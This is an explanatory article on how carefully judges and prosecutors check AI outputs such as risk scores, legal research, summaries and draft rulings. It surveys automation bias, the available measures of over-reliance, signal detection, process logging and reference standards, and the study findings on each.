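# Do judges and prosecutors check less carefully when they use AI? How review quality is measured, and what studies have found

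## What do AI tools do in courts and prosecutors' offices, and what is the human supposed to check?

Courts and prosecutors' offices use AI for prediction and for work with text. The predictive tools, called risk assessment instruments, score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested, and judges consult the scores when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. People use the text tools, which run on large language models (AI models that produce text), to search case law, summarise evidence and draft rulings. With both kinds of tool, a judge or prosecutor makes the decision and is responsible for it.

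Court rules rely heavily on the person who checks the AI's output. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the AI rules and guidance for New York's courts and found that they share one sequence of instructions: understand the tool, verify its output, then review and certify before filing. Judges there may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Where a judge adopts the state's 2026 model rule, every lawyer who files AI-assisted papers, including prosecutors, must "carefully review" them. The rules don't explain how to do this, and the work required depends a good deal on the kind of output.

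### Four kinds of output

**A risk score** is a number or category that gives the reviewer very little to check. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American instrument, adds up points for nine factors such as age, pending charges and past convictions. A judge can confirm that those inputs are right, but can't verify the score from one defendant's outcome. A 30% chance of rearrest isn't disproved when the defendant is not rearrested, and if the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done.

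The last thing to check is what the tool left out. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the tool's prediction as *f(X)*, where *X* is the recorded data, and the judge's as *g(X, U, ε)*. Here *U* stands for case-specific facts missing from the data, and *ε* for noise, meaning noticeable cues that predict little. Careful review of a score means adding *U* and keeping out *ε*. This is hard because their example of *U* is remorse and their example of *ε* is demeanour, and a judge looks for remorse in the defendant's demeanour. A judge has room to improve on the tool's predictions, but also plenty of room to make them worse. A systematic review that they cite put the accuracy of pretrial instruments at 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale (the "area under the curve") where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, the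 tool ranks the pair correctly 64 to 73 times in 100.

**A recommendation on a legal requirement** says whether a filing meets a legal test and cites authorities. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, described this use to Wu of the *Washington Post* for *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. He said the court submits the parties' pleadings and receives an assessment of whether good law supports them. The reviewer has to check that each cited case exists, that it holds what the output claims, that it binds this court, and that it fits the facts at hand. Links to the sources make it quick to check that a case exists, but the other checks require reading.

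Even a perfect check of the citations doesn't show what an AI tool left out. Williams distinguishes errors in the output, such as a misquoted case, from omissions, such as a controlling decision that the tool never found. A reviewer can check the output against the record but can find omissions only by redoing the research, because nothing in the text points to them. One New York judge has complained of AI-generated filings that ignore controlling appellate authority; every citation in such a filing could be genuine. Stanford University researchers found in 2024 that two leading legal research products made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both vendors told Wu that their products have improved significantly since.

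**A summary of a file** condenses its transcripts, exhibits and reports. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, gave Wu the example of an age discrimination suit in which he would upload all the evidence and ask for a list of any statements that appear discriminatory. He could then trace each one back to its page. A judge surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna et al., 2026) had heard that a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Searching the transcript exposes that kind of error. But if the tool leaves out a discriminatory remark, someone has to read the depositions to find it, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

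**A draft ruling or charging memo** summarises the facts, makes legal claims, and gives reasoning and a result. In a charging memo, a prosecutor compares the evidence with each element of an offence and proposes a charge. The reviewer has to check the facts against the file and the law against its sources, then ask whether the stated reasons are really the reasons for the decision. Rodriguez, Patterson and Samantha Jessner, who is testing a tool in a Los Angeles pilot, all told Wu that they decide first and ask for a draft afterwards. A judge who works in that order can compare the draft with her own conclusion, which a prosecutor who reads a finished memo before opening the file can't do.

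### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, one of whom is Judge Rodriguez. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 judges, drawn at random from a list of 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, in proportion to the number of each type. Of the 502, 112 (22.3%) replied. Among respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

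The 61.6% figure is somewhat uncertain because, when later asked about tasks, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the tools. Judges reported using AI mainly for legal research (30.0%) and document review (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other papers filed in cases. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff (39.8% for legal research), though some wrote that they did not know what their staff did.

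With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, but that accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for any differences between those who replied and the 78% who did not. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, or users may have preferred not to admit using AI, and Jaitley and colleagues cannot tell which. Only six appeals judges took part, and the survey excluded prosecutors and state judges, who make up most of the judges in the United States. All twelve tools listed were language-model products, so the results don't cover risk scores. The questions covered use, training, policy and attitudes, but not how carefully judges check the tools' output.

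### Automation bias

The usual name for the worry is automation bias: the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own checking, so that its errors pass into the decision. It takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output although other information at hand contradicts it, as when a judge detains someone on a score computed from another man's record. In an omission error, a person misses something because the tool did not flag it, as when a prosecutor overlooks an alibi witness whom the summary left out. (Williams also writes of "errors of omission", but there the phrase means the gap in the tool's output. In the psychological literature it means the human's failure to notice.)

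The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. The term was in use by 1996, when it appeared in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA paper on automated decision aids by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

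The psychologist Skitka describes a cleaner test in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

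In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, neither telling them that they must verify every directive nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced the number of wrong directives they followed. Training that explained the bias reduced that number from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on missed events. The students were pressing buttons within seconds, which is very different from a judge reviewing a file over a week. Still, the New York rules rely mostly on an instruction to verify. Professional experience may not be much protection either. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency, a related lapse in which people monitor a machine too loosely. They found that it affects experts as well as novices when several tasks compete for attention, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

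Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where a person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. A log showing that a judge opened the cited case would rule out only the weak kind. They also argue that an error is not automation bias if the person had no reasonable time to check. One judge in the federal survey, who has carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, thinks they would probably not catch an invented citation in a brief unless opposing counsel pointed it out. Missing a citation under that caseload may be overload rather than automation bias, but the error still enters the decision, so a study of review quality has to count it.

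Judges relied on other people's drafts long before AI. Anchoring is the tendency for a starting point to influence the final judgment. A judge who starts from a clerk's proposed sentence of five years will tend to end up nearer five than one who starts from a blank page. This can happen even to someone who checks everything. Automation bias is the tendency to skip a check, or disregard its result, because a tool has already produced an answer. Anchoring and automation bias are easily confused. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that editing the work of human employees already carries a risk of glossing over some nuance, and that AI multiplies the risk. To show that AI has an effect beyond that of a human draft, a researcher would have to give judges the same flawed draft, labeled as either a clerk's or a machine's, and compare how many errors survive. Comparing an AI draft with no draft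 mixes the two effects, though it may still be the right comparison for a court whose judges have no clerks.

### Where the saved time comes from

If a memo that used to take a prosecutor four hours now takes two, the prosecutor may have spent less time searching, because the tool found the relevant pages, or less time typing, because it produced the text. The prosecutor may also have spent less time checking, and only that lowers review quality. Judges who praise these tools mostly describe saving time on searching and writing. Rodriguez told Wu that his clerks would need 30 minutes to an hour to build a chronology that the tool produces at once, and Patterson said that editing a draft is always quicker than starting from scratch. These remarks don't show whether time spent checking also fell.

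Searching and checking also overlap. A clerk who builds a chronology by hand reads the file and comes across documents that nobody asked about. When a tool does the search, the clerk no longer does that incidental reading. Unless something replaces it, the time saved should count as a reduction in checking, even though everyone involved would describe it as time saved on searching.

When assisted and unaided reviewers handle the same kind of case, do the assisted reviewers let through errors that their own work would have caught, and are their final decisions better or worse overall? An aid can lead people to miss such errors and still improve their decisions overall, as it did in Skitka's experiment. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly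 and lost about six on the twelve that it got wrong. If the aid had failed on a quarter of the events and the students had behaved the same way, they would have done worse than the students without it. Whether a tool helps therefore depends on both how often it is wrong and how well people catch its errors.

The best reason to expect a loss in legal work is that summaries can leave material out. If a reviewer can find omissions only by redoing the work, one who saves most of that time has almost certainly not checked for them. Williams cites a related "verification-value paradox", that checking a tool's output can use up the time the tool saves. This argument seems very hard to refute for omissions, but it is weaker for errors visible in the output, because opening a linked case takes far less time than finding it did.

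People who read long files by hand also miss things. A tool that reliably finds most of what matters could leave them better informed than a hurried reading would, with more time for the hard parts of the case. People can also err by trusting a tool too little. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes then reject its advice even where it outperforms human judgment. The case that AI improves review is strongest when reviewers use it in addition to reading the file themselves. Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and treats AI as an extra set of eyes. A judge who works that way adds a check but gives up much of the time saving.

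## How can careful review be measured?

Researchers use three kinds of measures, because a correct decision does not by itself show that the reviewer was careful. A prosecutor who signs an AI-drafted memo without opening the file will be right whenever the memo is right, and one who reads every page can still charge the wrong offence. Correctness measures score the final decision. Reliance measures compare the decision with the AI output and with what the reviewer would have decided without it. Process measures record how the reviewer worked, such as how long they spent and which documents they opened.

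Whether a decision is correct matters most to the people whose cases are decided. EDPS (2025), published by the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A signature alone has no such impact. Reliance and process measures help explain why correctness changed. They can also reveal careless review that has done little damage so far because the tool is usually right.

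### Correctness of the decision

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the answer researchers treat as correct (the reference standard). That answer can be hard to establish. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 16 of which reported accuracy.

Accuracy gives every error equal weight, but courts consider some errors worse than others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treat a bail decision as a classification of what the defendant would do if released. Imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed a crime is a false positive, and releasing someone who then commits one is a false negative. For file review, the usual measures are recall, the share of defective files that the reviewer flags, and precision, the share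 of flagged files that are defective. Skimming usually lowers recall first, because reviewers miss defects they don't look for.

Even with errors split this way, a correctness score mixes the quality of the tool with the quality of the review. If a tool is right on 95% of files, a reviewer who accepts everything scores 95%, and a reviewer who checks every file carefully might score the same. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look separately at the files the tool got wrong.

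### Reliance on the tool

The error-detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the human reviewer rejects or corrects. If a tool makes 40 mistakes and reviewers catch 30, the rate is 75%. Researchers need to know which outputs were wrong to calculate this rate, so they often add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the output.

A low error-detection rate doesn't show that the AI made anyone less careful, because people working alone might have missed the same things. Over-reliance adds that comparison. It means accepting a wrong AI output on a question the reviewer would have answered correctly without it. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct AI output and deciding wrongly as a result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possibilities when a reviewer's own answer and the AI's differ in correctness:

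| Reviewer's own answer | AI output | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |

Where the reviewer and the AI would have given the same answer anyway, nobody can infer reliance from the final decision.

Published figures for over-reliance don't all use this definition. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments used what they call the traditional view, which counts accepting any wrong output as over-reliance, even if it matches a mistake the reviewer had already made. Ten others used a newer pair of ratios that count only the four rows above. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct self-reliance among cases in which the reviewer began right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is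 the share of correct AI reliance among cases in which the reviewer began wrong and the AI was right. A reviewer who never over-relied or under-relied would score 1 on both.

These ratios require a first answer, so 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to decide, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. This design suits judges who decide before they ask for a draft. But a prosecutor who starts from the finished memo would have to write down her own answer first, which means doing work she might otherwise skip.

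A randomised comparison avoids this. Researchers let chance decide who gets the AI, run the tool on every file (including those of unaided reviewers, who never see the output), and pick out the items on which it was wrong. Then:

over-reliance = accuracy of unaided reviewers on those items − accuracy of assisted reviewers on those items

The unaided group stands in for what the assisted group would have done alone. The difference between the groups is an average, so it doesn't identify which reviewers over-relied on the AI. It is also a net figure, because wrong AI output can help some reviewers. For example, a wrong summary might cite the page that contains the right date, leading a reviewer to find a date they would have missed alone. Such cases offset some of the harm, so the share of items on which the AI misled reviewers is at least as large as the difference.

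Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used much the same comparison to count over-reliance in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They tested a tool for a Los Angeles court on law students, who caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unaided students had got right.

### How assistance can help overall and still weaken checking

Suppose unaided reviewers are right on 85% of items, and do equally well on those that the AI gets right and those that it gets wrong. Assisted reviewers are right on 97% of items where the AI is right and on 50% where it is wrong. The error-detection rate is 50%, over-reliance is 85 − 50 = 35 percentage points, and reviewers wrongly reject 3% of the AI's correct outputs. (On the traditional view, over-reliance would be 50%, because that count includes the 15% that people get wrong anyway.)

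If the tool is right 90% of the time, the overall accuracy of assisted reviewers is:

0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 50% = 92.3%

Reviewers with the AI tool get 923 of 1,000 items right, against 850 for unaided reviewers. They make 108 more correct decisions on the 900 items where the AI is right and 35 fewer on the 100 where it is wrong. The tool is a success on these numbers, but overall accuracy alone doesn't show that people using it let through 35 errors they would have caught without it.

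As with Skitka's students, the balance depends on how often the tool is wrong. Writing *p* for the tool's accuracy, assistance breaks even when:

0.97*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*) = 0.85, so *p* = 0.35 / 0.47 ≈ 74.5%

Below that level, assistance makes decisions less accurate. A court that measured the benefit on simple cases, where the tool is right 90% of the time, could therefore lose accuracy if it started using the tool on a type of case where the tool is right 70% of the time.

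Both assumptions here are rather generous. The first is that reviewers would behave the same way as the tool got worse. They might instead notice its mistakes and check more, which would lower the break-even point. They might also check less as the tool got better. The second is that unaided reviewers do as well on the items the AI gets wrong as on the rest, but some files are hard for everyone. If unaided reviewers were right on only 60% of the items the AI gets wrong, over-reliance would be 10 points instead of 35, with the same error-detection rate of 50%. A researcher therefore has to measure unaided accuracy on those same items rather than use the unaided group's overall accuracy.

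### Why override rates don't measure care

The easiest measure of reliance for a court to collect is how often its judges agree with the tool or override it. But a court can't safely infer rubber-stamping from agreement near 100%, or independent judgment from regular overrides.

In the worked example, assisted reviewers override the AI on 77 of 1,000 items: 50 where it is wrong and 27 where it is right. A reviewer who overrode 77 outputs at random would have the same override rate, but would catch only about 8 of the 100 wrong outputs and change about 69 right ones to wrong. Their accuracy would be about 84%, slightly worse than working alone.

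Agreement is also common among people who have never seen the tool's output. Unaided reviewers in the example would match the AI on 78% of items because both are usually right. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which cases were randomly assigned to determine whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation at a bail hearing. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, and the 75.5% figure alone does not show that the judge deferred to the tool three times out of four.

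One response is to count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI in those cases. They compare this level with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. This is a better measure than raw agreement, but they show that a person can have exactly the right level of reliance and still decide badly.

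If a reviewer and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 70, the reviewer is right on the other 30. When the file contains enough information to settle every question, an ideal reviewer follows the AI on exactly those 70 and scores 100. A reviewer who also follows the AI 70 times, but picks the questions at random, will on average follow it on 49 of the 70 where it is right and keep her own answer on 9 of the 30 where she is right, for a score of 58. She would score 70 if she always followed the AI.

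Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. They separate it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The second reviewer's problem is entirely discrimination loss, so a court should give her a better way to check the advice, or more time to check it. Telling her to override the AI more often would not fix the problem.

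Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to how carefully judges review cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge's responsiveness, meaning the chance that she follows the tool where she would otherwise have decided differently. In one version, she follows the tool more as she sees it in more of her cases. In another, she follows it less as it flags more people as high risk, because her capacity to act on warnings is limited. In a third, she follows it less after seeing it make mistakes. These are models rather than findings about particular judges. But if the second version is right, overrides would rise in a court that reset its tool to flag more defendants, even if no one read the files more closely.

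### Signal detection: better judgment or a different threshold?

Reviewers who miss more defects might have become worse at recognising them, or they might be demanding more evidence before they flag a file. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that defective files usually look more suspect to the reviewer than sound ones, but that some sound files look more suspect than some defective ones. The reviewer flags every file that looks suspect enough to exceed some threshold.

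Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of sound and defective files, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell them apart at all. The threshold, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate them as:

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

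*H*, the hit rate, is the share of defective files that the reviewer flags. *F*, the false alarm rate, is the share of sound files that she flags. Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is about 0.84.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 100 are defective. Reviewers working without AI find 80% of the defective files and wrongly flag 20% of the sound ones. Reviewers using AI find 60% and wrongly flag 5%.

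| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Defects missed | 20 | 40 |
| Sound files wrongly flagged, of 900 | 180 | 45 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 800 | 915 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0 | 0.70 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 91.5% even though missed defects double from 20 to 40. There are nine sound files for every defective one, so the drop in false alarms outweighs the additional missed defects.

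The assisted reviewers are slightly better at telling sound files from defective ones (their sensitivity is higher). They miss more defects because they have become much more reluctant to flag a file, and that reluctance can be corrected. If they kept their new sensitivity but lowered their threshold for flagging until they found 80% of defects again, they would wrongly flag about 14.5% of sound files, compared with 20% for the unaided reviewers.

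Whether the change is bad depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Assisted reviewers wrongly flag 135 fewer files but miss 20 more defects, or 6.75 fewer false flags for each additional missed defect. If a false flag takes up five minutes of a clerk's time and a missed defect costs a debtor part of her wages, the change does much more harm than good. If the defects are typing errors in an address, the change may be worthwhile.

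Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help, three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI did. Their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift in threshold.

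In that study, participants became more willing to say yes, whereas the reviewers in the example above became less willing to flag. Which errors become more common therefore depends on the task and the tool. In forensic matching, a lower threshold for declaring a match means more false accusations. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no more stable, and Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That conclusion seems too broad for a study that gave word puzzles to members of the public, and it is not a finding about judges.

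The same method applies to checking an AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal that the human has to detect. The hit rate is then the error-detection rate, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. In the first worked example these were 50% and 3%, which gives a *d′* of 1.88 and a *c* of 0.94. Those reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones fairly well, but they tend to accept an output when they are unsure.

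The main practical obstacle is that defects are rare. In the Los Angeles trial, only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group concerned a case with a defect serious enough for outright rejection, so catching one more defect raises the hit rate by nine percentage points.

### Process: what the reviewer did

Process measures don't require anyone to know the right answer, so they are attractive to a court that has no time to re-examine its own decisions, but they all measure careful review only indirectly.

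**Time** is the most common measure and probably the most misleading. Suppose a reviewer used to spend twelve minutes finding the relevant pages and eight minutes reading them, and with an AI tool she takes eleven minutes in total. She may now spend three minutes searching and eight reading, in which case she checks those pages as thoroughly as before. She may also spend seven minutes searching and only four reading. Total time doesn't distinguish these cases, so a faster review may reflect only quicker searching.

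Researchers can learn more from review time by separating time spent on the source documents from time spent on the AI's text, or by comparing tasks that need a lot of searching with tasks that need little. Worledge and colleagues compared tasks. Their assisted reviewers saved about a third of their time on requirements that involve searching several pages for a fact, but only 7% on a requirement where the evidence is in a known place. Accuracy rose on both. We would expect this pattern if most of the saving came from searching, but the reviewers may also have checked somewhat less.

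Review time is better evidence that a check did not happen than that it did. Nobody can read a 55-page file in 40 seconds, but a reviewer who takes a long time may have been on the phone. Courts also cannot rely on asking people how much time they saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers AI-drafted replies to patients, found that measured time savings were inconsistent even though many clinicians felt less burdened.

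**Recording which sources a reviewer opens** comes closer to measuring verification. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on a reading each time they wanted to see it for ten seconds, and two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. The log therefore recorded whether participants had opened all the necessary readings before accepting the aid's diagnosis. In earlier experiments of this kind, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not made all the necessary checks.

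A few people had made the checks and followed the wrong diagnosis anyway. Some of them may have seen the contradiction and decided to trust the machine. Manzey and colleagues suggest that others were "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that they went through the usual clicks without taking in what was on the screen. If a judge never clicked on a source, that is therefore good evidence that the judge didn't check it, but a click is only weak evidence that the judge read it. Logs of cited sources also can't show whether anyone looked for omissions. To test that, a researcher would have to list in advance the pages that a proper check requires, including those the tool did not cite.

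**Edits** are the natural measure for drafts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that accepting or rejecting a whole output makes little sense for text, because a person can adopt some of a draft's claims and reject others, or accept its argument but not its recommendation. They propose measures such as normalised edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final version, adjusted for length.

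The number of edits depends on the quality of the draft as well as the care of the reader. A draft may have few edits because it was excellent or because nobody read it. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. A judge can rewrite every paragraph in her own style and leave an invented citation in place, while deleting the word "not" may reverse the ruling. Comparing the final text with a list of known errors in the draft is much more informative, because it shows which errors the reviewer caught and so gives an error-detection rate.

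Evidence from medicine suggests that editing can be very effective at correcting visible mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also says that omissions may be particularly hard to find. A legal study that planted only visible errors, such as false quotations, would therefore probably overstate how well people review summaries.

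**Confidence** is a useful measure only when compared with accuracy. Researchers ask reviewers to rate how sure they are of each decision, from 0 to 100, and compare the ratings with how often the reviewers are right. If people with an AI tool become more confident without becoming more accurate, they have probably mistaken the tool's fluency for evidence. In the Los Angeles trial, confidence rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and accuracy rose by 5.3 points.

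Averages can also hide overconfidence, so researchers need to compare confidence with accuracy separately for the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong. The assisted reviewers in the first worked example are right 92.3% of the time. If they reported 92% confidence on every item, they would look almost perfectly calibrated overall, even though they would be right only half the time on the items where the AI is wrong.

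## How can a decision be scored when the right answer is disputed or unknown?

Accuracy, error-detection rates and over-reliance can only be measured against a reference standard. Almost any careful reader would agree on whether a file contains a signed declaration, but reasonable judges disagree on questions such as whether to jail a defendant until trial, and nobody learns what would have happened under the opposite decision. Researchers have used several standards, listed here roughly from firmest to weakest: statutory checklists, expert panels, later events (such as rearrest), appeals, and ratings of written judgments.

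### Checkable legal requirements

Worledge and colleagues built their standard for the Los Angeles court from requirements that a file either meets or doesn't. In these cases, companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors. If a debtor doesn't respond, the company asks for a default judgment, a win without a trial. California law still requires the company to prove its claim from its own papers. Among other things, it must show who has owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off, and it must have sued within four years of the last payment.

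Worledge and colleagues collected 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. Their team, led by a practising lawyer, worked with the court's judges and research attorneys on a guide that broke each requirement into smaller questions. A case failed a requirement if it failed any of its questions. Three law students read each case independently, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the majority answer became the label. The team decided against using the court's past decisions as the standard because the court had made them under severe time pressure. By that standard, a tool that caught a defect the court had missed would have been scored as wrong.

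Raw agreement between readers can be misleading when nearly every file is sound. Two people who each approve 95 files in 100 at random, without reading any, will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader gives each answer. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

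| Requirement | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor's address | 95% | 0.77 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 97% | 0.65 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 0.61 |
| Last payment date and time limit | 88% | 0.60 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 92% | 0.50 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 100% | – |
| Sworn declaration | 100% | – |

For the written-off balance, 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.50 imply that readers would have agreed on 84% of files by chance. Their actual agreement was 8 percentage points above chance, half of the 16 points possible. The last two rows have no kappa because the readers found every case valid, so actual and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

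By the usual convention, these values show moderate to substantial agreement. The team thought that could be better, so they added the third reading. If two equally careful readers make independent mistakes and agree on 92% of files, each is wrong on about 4%, and a majority of three is wrong on about 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is a best case, because people who follow the same guide and read the same bad scan tend to make the same mistakes. Even that rate matters when defects are rare. If 5% of files are defective, there is one wrong label for every ten defective files.

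By these labels, the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for example because the company had sued too late. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and required the company to correct its papers first in 32%. Worledge and colleagues call these lower bounds because they did not count answers that readers marked "unclear", though only 11 of 8,400 answers were marked that way. The 4% figure comes from seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and at a 4% rate it would wrongly grant about 1,200 of them.

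About half of the cases came from a random sample of requests for judgment. The court rejected none of these for failing the requirements covered by the audit, although six had defects serious enough to reject them outright. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements against about 55 pages.

For this reason, researchers have to compare AI-assisted review with the review that people actually do. Assisted reviewers who caught 60% of the serious defects would fall well short of a perfect reviewer but do much better than a court that caught none of six. But a baseline this low also makes it easy for a tool to look good. In the later experiment, law students working without AI caught 73% of the most serious defects when they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. A court that gave its staff the checklist and extra time might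 get much of the improvement without AI.

Even this standard can change. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. If the judges adopt it, some files that count as sound today will count as defective, and reviewers' scores will change even if the reviewers work as before.

### Expert panels

For questions they can't settle with a checklist, such as whether the evidence justifies a charge or whether a judgment is well reasoned, researchers can ask several experts and treat their shared answer as correct.

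In *Courts of Tomorrow*, a randomised trial of an AI assistant for Pakistani trial judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) asked two experienced lawyers to compare 90 pairs of judgments. Excluding ties, the lawyers preferred the same judgment in 73.0% of pairs. If each was equally likely to favour either text, they would have agreed on half the pairs by chance, which makes kappa about 0.46. That is slightly below the lowest value in the Los Angeles audit. A reviewer who disagreed with one of these lawyers on a quarter of the pairs would not necessarily be careless, since the two lawyers disagreed with each other about that often.

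Researchers can get a firmer standard by keeping only the cases on which the whole expert panel agrees, but this excludes the hard cases, where careful reading probably matters most. If they keep the split cases and accept either answer, they will miss some carelessness. Reporting both results seems best. Either way, the experts have to work without seeing the AI output or each other's answers. Otherwise they may repeat the AI's mistake, and the researchers will record it as the right answer.

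### Later events and selective labels

After a bail decision, court records show whether a released defendant came back for trial, and police records show whether officers arrested him again. Neither can show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that researchers want to improve.

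Suppose that 20 of every 100 defendants would miss court if released. A judge working alone releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. A judge with a risk score releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. The failure rate among released defendants falls from 15% to 10%, so the second judge looks more accurate. But 68 of the defendants the first judge released came to court, compared with 54 for the second judge, which means the second judge jailed 14 more people who would have come. Those detentions don't appear in the records as errors, and a judge who jailed everyone would have no recorded errors.

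The gap can be large. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports on a jurisdiction where judges released 69% of defendants without bail and set bail for the other 31%. Of those released without bail, 15% failed to appear. Of all those assigned bail, 45% eventually got out and 9% failed to appear. So of every 1,000 defendants, about 131 missed court and about 170 never got out. If judges had released everyone, the share missing court could have been anywhere from 13% (if all 170 had turned up) to 30% (if none had).

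The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this ignores anything the judge saw that isn't in the data, such as a gang tattoo. If judges jail people partly for good reasons of this kind, the jailed group is riskier than its records suggest. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

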